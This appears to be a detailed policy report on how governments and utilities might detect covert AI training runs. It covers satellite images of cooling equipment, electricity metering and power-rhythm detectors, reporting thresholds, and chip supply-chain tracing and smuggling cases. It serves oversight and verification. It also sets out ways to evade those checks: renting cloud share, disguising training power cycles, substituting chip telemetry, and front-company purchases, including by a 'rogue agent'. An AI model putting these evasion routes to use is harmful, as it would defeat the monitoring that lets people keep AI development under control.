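Koopmanschap and Barten's second reason for placing the limit near 10 MW is that the cooling equipment changes at about that size. They assume roughly 1 kW of heat per H100-equivalent. The table combines their analysis with the size of run each site could complete in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation.

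| Site, in H100-equivalents | Heat | 90-day run, in FLOP | Typical cooling | How common on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, in great numbers | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ | Rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | The same |
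| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would look odd because it would be a small building with large cooling towers. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, while cooling towers mostly serve buildings at least nine times that size. A site with 1,000 needs the same box-shaped cooling units found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling would not attract attention.

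The percentages support this argument less well than they appear to. Cooling towers stand on 3 percent of smaller buildings and central chillers on 3 percent of all buildings, so neither is more suspicious on frequency alone. Towers are more distinctive in appearance, since those at a 10 MW site form tall rows on the ground, while most small buildings with a tower have a modest one on the roof. But some large data centres don't use towers. OpenAI's Abilene site has air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI identified by their long rows of fans. An analyst who searched only for towers would miss sites like that, and one who counted chillers might do better than Koopmanschap and Barten expect somewhere between 1 and 10 MW.

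Aircraft and drones can get closer than satellites, photograph a building from the side and resolve details a few centimetres across. Koopmanschap and Barten rate them as partly effective at 1,000 H100-equivalents, a scale at which they expect satellites to fail. But a sharper image of an ordinary chiller doesn't reveal what the chiller is cooling.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites that nobody is trying to hide, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that their chances drop sharply below that size. Concealment raises that limit about tenfold. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites between 10,000 and 100,000. Over 90 days, sites in that range could complete runs of 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger figure is a third of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

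They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. They also describe concealment as under-investigated. Even so, a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about three months, and their analysis gives little reason to think a satellite would identify it, even if no one tried to hide it.

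### When the building is visible but the run is not

*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that governments working together could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. Even if that is right, the remaining 1.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 would have been enough for nearly 70 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same time.

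Most of the chips in the other 98.5 percent are in buildings that anyone can see, but images of those buildings reveal very little about a training run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and think they may struggle even to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. A cluster also looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Some AI data centres even lack the usual outdoor equipment, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power.

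Images are least useful for identifying who is using the machines. Epoch AI used five high-resolution images of Google's Omaha site, along with other sources, to estimate that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies its computers with 237 MW. Yet it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". A covert run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy less than 2 percent of a site that size. If a front company rented that share of a similar data centre, nobody would need to clear land or install a chiller. The run would use about 4 MW, which is less than the cooling model's margin of error, and the machines might well have been doing another customer's work otherwise.

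For a developer without its own hardware, renting is also far cheaper than buying. The cheapest covert run would therefore use rented hardware, and the visibility of large data centres would not prevent it. A satellite search would miss such a run at any size a provider was willing to host.

Imagery is most useful against a developer that insists on owning its machines and wants a run well above 10²⁵ FLOP. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs roughly 40 to 60 MW, depending on the chips, and cooling that much hardware takes a great deal of equipment. Someone still needs a reason to examine the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends satellite and aerial images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites, which require an authority with the right to go inside. Before any inspection, an analyst who knows the address can count the cooling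 units and calculate the largest run the site could support.

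## What electricity use gives away

An electricity company has a customer's name, an address and a continuous measurement of the power going into the building, all of which a satellite analyst lacks. Anyone who wants to run thousands of chips from a public grid must first arrange the supply, so the company often knows about a site before anyone else does. Noticing the site is therefore nearly automatic, but recognizing a training run is harder because the company sells power by the kilowatt-hour and has little commercial reason to ask what the customer computes with it.

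### What a customer reveals by asking for power

A customer asks for capacity, which is the most the site will draw at any moment. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a capacity of 4 to 6 MW.

A request for 1 MW is routine. A large hospital or a cold store might need that much, and the utility mostly checks whether the local cables and transformers can carry it. For 10 MW, the utility often has to build something, such as a dedicated line or a small substation, so its planners will want to know who the customer is and when the load will arrive. A request for 100 MW normally involves the high-voltage transmission network, and engineers have to study how the new load would affect other customers' supply. PJM, which operates the grid in part of the eastern United States, has proposed doing such studies in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched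 large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That review would take four times as long as the training run.

Planners are also starting to ask what the computers are for. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the grid, sent grid companies a list of recommended actions on computing loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) recommends asking each customer for its highest and lowest demand by season, its growth plans, how fast its load can rise and fall, and how much of the power goes to computers instead of cooling. It also recommends asking what the facility is used for, and its suggested answers include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and inference (running a finished model to answer users). If a site later switches from mining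 or data storage to AI training, NERC wants planners to review it again. NERC also recommends testing new sites at full load, where possible, with the computers installed and running.

These questions are about keeping the grid stable, and grid companies face no penalty for not asking them. The list went to the companies that plan and run the transmission network, but a site of 4 to 6 MW would usually connect to local lines. A front company can also give a false answer, which would not stop the run but would give investigators a document to compare with what they later find.

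If a building already has enough capacity, its operator doesn't need to send the utility a revealing request for more, and the utility may notice nothing until consumption rises. Koopmanschap and Barten add that utility records miss any site that generates its own power, and that policies encouraging data centres to do so may make on-site generation look normal. But generators can also be noticed, as the turbines in Memphis were.

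### Who else draws a flat load

Once a site is running, the utility's main record of it is the meter, which for business customers typically logs consumption every 15 minutes to an hour. An office's power use rises in the morning and falls in the evening, while a cluster in the middle of a training run uses nearly the same amount of power day and night for weeks.

That pattern rules out most offices, shops and schools, but not other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, businesses with a lot of refrigeration, or factories that run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the size of this group at three levels, using a 2023 estimate of data-centre numbers by Pilz and Heim.

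| Steady load | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Other customers with similar records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | Somewhere between 335 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets with extensive refrigeration, telephone exchanges |
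| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock work |

The top row's range is a 70 percent confidence interval. Pilz and Heim thought it was probably too low even in 2023, because their count left out data centres that companies run for themselves and many in China. The industry has grown a great deal since. The middle row is hardly an estimate, since it rests only on the fact that the number of data centres above 1 MW must lie between the other two counts. Koopmanschap and Barten put its lower end at 1,325, but if only 335 data centres exceed 10 MW, the number above 1 MW could in principle be nearly that low.

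Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to a covert AI training site because they also fill plain buildings with specialised chips. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 US mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. A utility that finds an unexplained 10 MW load in a warehouse would have good reason to suspect mining first.

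Koopmanschap and Barten say that a 0.1 MW load would blend in with millions of American businesses. That must be an overestimate if it means businesses with the same flat load. A million customers drawing 100 kW day and night would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and the entire US commercial sector uses roughly 1,400 TWh. The number of businesses with such a load is probably well below a million. Even 50,000 would be too many to visit, so their conclusion holds, but a search of meter records would rule out more businesses than they suggest.

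A typical utility might have only a few dozen customers at 10 MW, and its staff probably know most of them by name. They could ask each new one what it does and check the answer. For example, a paper mill takes deliveries of wood, and a hospital has patients. Other data centres and mines would be harder to check, because a plausible answer from them is hard to disprove from outside.

This group of difficult cases is growing quickly. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) cites an official estimate that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028.

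### What a bill can rule out

Electricity records are better at clearing sites than at incriminating them. Every calculation takes energy, so the energy a customer has bought sets a rough ceiling on the training it could have done:

largest possible run ≈ electricity used × FLOP per megawatt-hour

At 40 percent utilisation, and including cooling, a megawatt-hour is enough for about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP on H100s or 1.8 × 10²¹ on Blackwell chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 8,400 MWh on H100s or 5,500 MWh on Blackwell chips. Even at 50 percent utilisation, Blackwell chips would need more than 4,000 MWh. A site that has used less than 4,000 MWh since it opened has almost certainly not completed such a run, however long the run took.

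Electricity use sets only a loose upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done. The limit depends on which chips the customer has, and most customers who use enough electricity for a large training run will have spent it on something else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) leaves total energy out of its detection method, noting that it bounds the amount of computation only weakly when an operator is trying to mislead. But a utility could check the bills it already holds, without installing anything, and rule out nearly every small business.

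### The sizes at which rules apply

Several governments now require large electricity users to file reports, mostly to help plan the grid or save energy. The European Union has the lowest reporting threshold. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures to a European database. That much equipment is roughly 400 to 600 H100-equivalents, which could perform 1 to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so a site for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would normally exceed the threshold.

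However, the reports are annual and cover the previous calendar year. A run that lasted from January to March would not appear in one until May of the following year, more than a year after it ended. Operators also supply the figures themselves. A covert developer would have to file a report to look ordinary, and if it did not, someone could notice by checking its electricity account against the database.

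American limits are far higher. The Texas Legislature told the state's utility commission to write connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more, and allowed it to set a lower limit. Under Senate Bill 6, these customers must tell the utility whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to change or withdraw this one, so that utilities don't build for projects that never arrive. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the commission's draft rule, published in March 2026, which also includes substantial financial obligations. The law lets customers withhold or anonymise commercially sensitive details, and the commission must forbid utilities from sharing what customers tell them. These provisions protect honest companies but also make the information less useful to anyone looking for a covert run.

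In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. The orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts (Bracewell, 2026). The definition excludes sites attached to a power plant, which the orders treat separately. The orders also don't cover most of Texas or much of the Southeast and Northwest. The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland), so the final rules may differ by region.

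A separate federal order may cover smaller sites. In July 2026 FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file binding reliability standards for computing loads, along with criteria for who must register. Wilson and colleagues report that FERC left the size limit to NERC, and they expect registration to expose companies to penalties of up to about $1.6 million per violation per day. The criteria NERC proposed in the spring, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), would require a site to register if it had at least 20 MW of connected load, at least 1 MW of it for computing, and a grid connection of 60 kilovolts or more.

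| Rule | Size limit | Largest 90-day run below it, in FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kW of computing equipment | 1 to 2 × 10²⁴ | Reporting began in 2024 |
| NERC registration | 20 MW | 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ | Proposed, with filing due by 31 December 2026 |
| FERC orders on large loads | 50 MW | About 10²⁶ | Grid operators filed proposals in November 2026 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ | Draft rule published in March 2026 |

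A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall well below all three American limits. Even a 20 MW limit would miss a run ten times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Lowering it to 4 MW would bring in many ordinary factories and hospitals. Restricting the rule to computing loads would avoid this, but a regulator would first have to know which loads were for computing.

At the other extreme, some proposed AI agreements set limits too low for any electricity rule to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, as much as a restaurant might use. The paper lists power monitoring as one of several ways to locate chips, along with supply-chain records, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. At that size,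 enforcement would have to rely almost entirely on the other methods.

### What illegal mining shows about hidden computing

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the best real record of people hiding large amounts of computing from an electricity company. Miners run their chips around the clock to earn digital coins. (Some miners hijack other people's cloud accounts instead, but then the utility has nothing unusual to notice.)

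Malaysia has one of the largest known problems with electricity theft by cryptocurrency miners. Its energy ministry reported in late 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had identified 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining since 2020, with losses of about $1.1 billion. Investigators there have used meter data, thermal drones and handheld sensors. The basic way to catch electricity theft is to compare the power sent through a local transformer with the total recorded by customers' meters, and look for a gap that normal losses in the wires can't explain.

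The average loss was about $80,000 per site. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 800 MWh, equal to a load of 90 kW for a year or 180 kW for six months. So the typical Malaysian mine was probably much smaller than a site for a 10²⁵ run, and many must have run for months before anyone stopped them. A utility can find sites this small, which is encouraging for observers, but the total includes only the sites it found and doesn't show what share it missed.

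That record is mostly about theft, and a covert training run has little reason to steal power. Electricity is usually a miner's largest running cost, so free power can turn a loss into a profit. The 8,400 MWh for a 10²⁵ run on H100s would cost about $840,000 at the same price, compared with $24 million to rent the chips. Stealing it would save only 3 or 4 percent of the budget, and the utility could measure the gap between the power it supplied and the power it billed for, and would have a financial motive to investigate. If a front company pays its bills on time, there is no such gap, and the utility has a financial reason to keep it as a customer.

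China's experience with bitcoin mining is closer to the case of a customer who may be paying for electricity. The government began a crackdown on mining in the spring of 2021, and the country's recorded share of world mining fell to zero that summer. By January 2022 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the share at about a fifth, which suggested a large underground industry. The estimate relies on miners' internet addresses, which can be misleading, and some of the mines may have avoided the public grid. Still, a great deal of mining seems to have continued for at least several months, even though China has state-owned grid companies, strong police powers and an official ban. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about three months by comparison.

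Mining is also easier to spread over many small sites than ordinary pretraining, because mining machines hardly need to communicate with each other. This weakens a hidden mining industry as evidence that someone could hide a single cluster of the same total size. China's figures show that bans and utility records together can leave a lot of computing undetected, but most of it may have been at sites much smaller than 4 MW.

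### The rhythm of a training run

A meter that takes readings fast enough can show the pattern of power use as well as the amount. Chips in a pretraining run draw more power while computing than while combining their corrections to the weights. In a large run they alternate between the two about once a second, so total power rises and falls at a regular rate.

The cycle shows up at the building's main cable because the chips work in step. If 3,300 chips dip together, the total dip is 3,300 times that of one chip. If they fluctuated independently, the changes would largely cancel, and the total would vary by only about 57 times as much as one chip, the square root of 3,300. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent of its peak during communication. At their figure of 850 watts per chip, the power draw of a 3,300-chip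 cluster would swing by roughly 0.8 MW every second or so.

Power use during inference fluctuates a lot, perhaps even more than in training, but without one dominant rhythm. Users' requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the software keeps adding new ones to the group it is processing.

The length of a training cycle also drifts as chips overheat and connections slow down. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency loses the signal when this happens. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting tone. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, they measure how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the rest:

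contrast = log (power at this frequency ÷ median power in the band)

A program then finds the path through the frames that collects the most contrast while changing frequency as little as possible:

score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Each step is a sixteenth of a cycle per second. A training run scores high because one bright line continues from frame to frame, even if it bends. Inference scores low because the program can only connect bits of noise. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

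With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected all undisguised training runs from a single five-minute recording when the rhythm drifted little or moderately, and 96 percent when it drifted most. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues tried 200 recordings for each setting, enough to show a large difference between methods.

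A meter can detect training cycles without exotic hardware if it takes two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to capture the cycle properly. A typical business meter logs a total every 15 minutes, which is 1,800 times too slow. Each total covers about 900 training cycles, so their fluctuations average out to a flat line on the utility's chart.

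### False alarms and disguised runs

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms every day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Inspectors watching 1,000 sites would have nearly 3,000 alarms a day to follow up. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each site's recordings from a whole day into one decision, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, this test raised three false alarms. With 5,000 sites, an inspector would expect about five to ten false leads a day.

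The same test caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise found. It flagged 44 percent in the first hour and 75 percent within six. It would probably have missed most of the other 13 percent however long it continued. But in a small training experiment, the disguise meant the operator needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator would need about 6,400 H100s instead of 3,300, or about twice as long, either of which would make the run easier to notice in other ways. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a large model could be quite different.

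All these detection rates come from simulated power data. The training half of the simulation builds on published measurements, but the engineers who developed it could not check it closely against whole data centres, because companies keep measurements from those sites private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. That makes the false-alarm rate the more doubtful result, because it depends on how innocent sites really behave. The method also picks up any strong, regular cycle at the right speed, including those produced by some kinds of inference that repeat the same steps in batches and by the power controller in one older Nvidia chip.

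Companies may also smooth out the swings for ordinary engineering reasons, since a load that rises and falls every second causes problems for a grid operator. Batteries or other equipment can absorb much of the variation before it reaches the main cable. An inspector might then have to put the meter closer to the chips, which requires access to the building.

### Measurements on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electricity use from the closest possible position, by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a program to sort them into training, inference and everything else. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been trained on. Training is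 most recognisable when the model's weights are updated, which never happens during inference. During the update, the chip mainly moves data in and out of memory and its power briefly dips.

They then recorded training disguised in four ways and tested each disguise with a detection program trained on the other three. The program caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, and adding a rule specifically to detect the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

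*Detecting hidden ML training with zero-overhead telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that the chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature, instead of a probe. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method's average accuracy was 98.2 percent, but that it fell to 42.6 percent for the disguise that was hardest to detect. Collecting these readings adds no overhead, but they pass through software that the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could replace them with readings recorded during innocent work. This is less of a problem if the operator is honest and the suspect is a customer renting the machines.

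*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector records a chip's current during the work its operator has declared, then flags any later current that doesn't match. The inspector doesn't need to guess in advance how a cheat might behave. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

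It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 3,300 chips would produce about 9,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. An inspector could perhaps ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, since a large run would use all the chips at once. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, so it doesn't test this.

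The method also depends on an accurate recording at the start. If the inspector forgets to record some legitimate activity, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. In Kimpson's test, when idle time was left out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and then miss it without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can catch some, but not all, of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking for an alarm.

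### Whether anyone is measuring

All of this work assumes that someone already suspects or supervises the site. Putting a probe on a chip requires access to the inside of a server, and even the building-level method needs a fast meter that the operator can't tamper with. Inspectors could install such meters at declared data centres under an international agreement, but a front company's warehouse would be undeclared and so wouldn't have one.

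The nearest equivalent in ordinary grid practice is equipment for studying faults. When a transmission line failed in Virginia in July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected almost at once, and Wilson and colleagues count more than 25 incidents in Texas in which the grid lost 100 to 450 MW of large computing loads. NERC now wants the owners of transmission lines to install recorders at computing sites. These would record continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when something went wrong. The sampling rate would depend on the site, so it is unclear whether the continuous recordings would reach two readings a second.

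NERC does not ask anyone to search these recordings for undeclared training, and few utilities are likely to do so on their own. When it surveyed grid companies about an earlier set of recommendations, most lacked adequate procedures even for the risks that computing loads pose to the grid. But if every site above 20 MW had recorders that sampled fast enough, a utility could run a test like that of Kimpson and colleagues on data it already had, at almost no extra cost, to check whether a customer that claimed to be mining bitcoin was really training a model.

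For a site of 4 to 6 MW, someone would have to pay for a faster meter. This would be a small expense for one suspicious building, and a utility might be able to install the meter on its own side of the connection without going inside. Screening every steady load of that size would be a much bigger undertaking and would probably need a law specifying what the utility should look for and whom it should tell.

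A run on a rented cluster is even harder to detect from the electricity supply. In most of the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, one run used 90 percent of the power that went to AI work. The method still worked when they reduced the run's share to 20 percent. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at Google's Omaha site would use less than 2 percent, well below the range they tested. Any legitimate training in the same building would also produce a rhythm. The main meter could not show which customer was responsible, but the owner of the machines can measure each server separately.

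## What chip purchases reveal

A covert developer that wants its own AI chips has to get them through companies that make, ship and sell them, and those companies keep records. The records exist before the chips produce any heat or use any electricity that could be measured. In its model of the cloud company CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that new chips took about three months to go into service in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. If a 90-day training run followed, the sales records would be four to six months old by the time the run ended.

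A purchase record links a quantity of chips to a name, an address and a payment, but it doesn't show what the buyer computes.

### From the factory to the rack

An advanced AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, joined by a specialised process called advanced packaging. Very few companies can make these parts or join them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging, that three companies make the memory, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

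| Step | Who does it | What they would normally have on record |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and packaging | Mostly TSMC | How many chips it made for each designer |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | How much memory each customer bought |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others | Direct customers, and some of the final users |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Serial numbers, the buyer and a delivery address |
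| Distribution | Many resellers | The next buyer |
| Transport | Freight firms, with customs offices at borders | Declared contents, value and destination |
| Payment | Banks | Who paid whom, and how much |
| Installation | The final buyer | Where the machines are and who uses them |

Every chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so counting any one of these gives an upper limit on how many chips the industry can have made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public database with estimates of how much of each the leading designers use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A hidden developer therefore has to obtain chips that one of these few companies made.

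Companies at the top of the supply chain have the most complete chip counts but know the least about who uses the chips. TSMC can count the chips it made for Nvidia, but it has no particular reason to know where they ended up. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to that immediate customer. A server maker knows who bought its servers but may never learn that they were resold.

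Resale involves far more people. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects reporting on the Chinese market for chips that the United States bars from export to China. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another a single order of 2,000. Chinese law doesn't forbid these sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

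The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $80 million, and a payment that large leaves records at both the buyer's bank and the seller's. A bank could ask where a three-month-old company got the money, and the answer might lead to whoever is secretly behind the company more directly than a delivery address would. But investors do give young AI companies that much, so the payment alone would not be suspicious. Only two of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared use financial intelligence.

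### The chips that researchers cannot trace

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 15 million it had earlier estimated for late that year. They write that researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to seven companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14.3 million, or 71 percent of the 20.2 million. CoreWeave, with 850,000, and xAI, with 550,000, owned the rest of the traced amount.

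Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and left 3.36 million in a category called "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The table shows how many 90-day runs each quantity could support at once, assuming a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3,300 H100-equivalents.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
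|---|---|---|---|
| Not traced to a named company | 4.5 million | 1,400 | 140 |
| "Other" | 3.36 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| Perhaps truly unaccounted for | 1 million | 300 | 30 |

These are very generous upper limits because they assume that every chip in the category is available and that someone has gathered the chips into clusters of the right size. Most are probably busy with ordinary work. There are at least dozens of smaller cloud companies, and Epoch AI thinks they may own most of the Nvidia chips in "Other". This category also includes Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, and many national computing projects. Such projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year.

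The company that sold the chips knows who each of these buyers is. Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and subtracts the chips of the owners it can identify from total sales to get the remainder, "Other". A buyer that has never published its chip count will end up in "Other" even if it is in regular contact with Nvidia.

The subtraction also makes the remainder sensitive to small errors elsewhere. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by about a million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 300 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole estimate of what is truly unaccounted for. A missing cluster of 3,300 chips wouldn't show up in ownership statistics like these.

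Koopmanschap and Barten use one million H100-equivalents as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too loose to be useful for a single site, because a cluster that large would be nearly the size of Colossus 2, one of the most conspicuous industrial sites in the world. The figure is better read as a limit on the combined size of all hidden clusters.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and if the share in "Other" stayed the same, that category would hold more than 8 million of them.

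### Front companies in the smuggling cases

Chip smuggling is the best available evidence on how well sellers and governments notice purchases through front companies. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since then, buyers with a strong reason to hide have ordered large numbers of chips in other companies' names.

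The largest prosecution concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 for customers in China. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 40 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at once. At least $510 million of the servers went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

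Supermicro's own compliance staff also had doubts. As the orders grew, they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). But the accused included a company co-founder and a manager in its Taiwan office, who allegedly got the holds lifted and undermined the audits. The company audited the buyer in August 2025, the US Department of Commerce arranged an inspection that December, and prosecutors brought charges in March 2026. The Department of Justice did not say in its announcement what started the FBI's investigation.

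The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). That was almost two and a half years before the charges came. One of the three men, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder denies the charges.

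The charges came seven months after the August audit and three months after the Commerce inspection, which is slow compared with a training run. A developer that received its chips in May 2025 could have finished a 90-day run at about the time of the audit. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer lacked the space to store or use the servers it was ordering. Someone who compared its orders with its data centres' power supply might have noticed this much earlier.

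A case against the company Hao Global is closer in size to a single run. Based on a plea deal, Epoch AI puts the number of H100s that reached China at 1,776, nearly as many chips as DeepSeek-V3 needed. In a newer and much larger case, federal agents arrested the head of a California technology company in October 2026 over $300 million worth of Nvidia servers (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). At the average price in the Supermicro case, the servers would amount to about 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

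Comparing import figures with a count of installed machines can expose a gap without an informant. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Bloomberg reported the gap of about 50,000, which Epoch AI treats as an allegation that may have an innocent explanation. The chips could be in storage or in transit, for example.

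Nvidia also checks some purchases before anyone alleges wrongdoing. Epoch AI recounts how a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so big that Nvidia insisted on visiting the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. A front buying the hardware for a 10²⁵ run would spend about two-thirds as much, so it might also get a visit. But an engineer checking the installation may be satisfied if the machines are running, and Epoch AI still counts William's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

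EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five prosecutions and finds that they involve companies that appeared legitimate. A rogue agent buying chips through a front company would look roughly the same to a seller.

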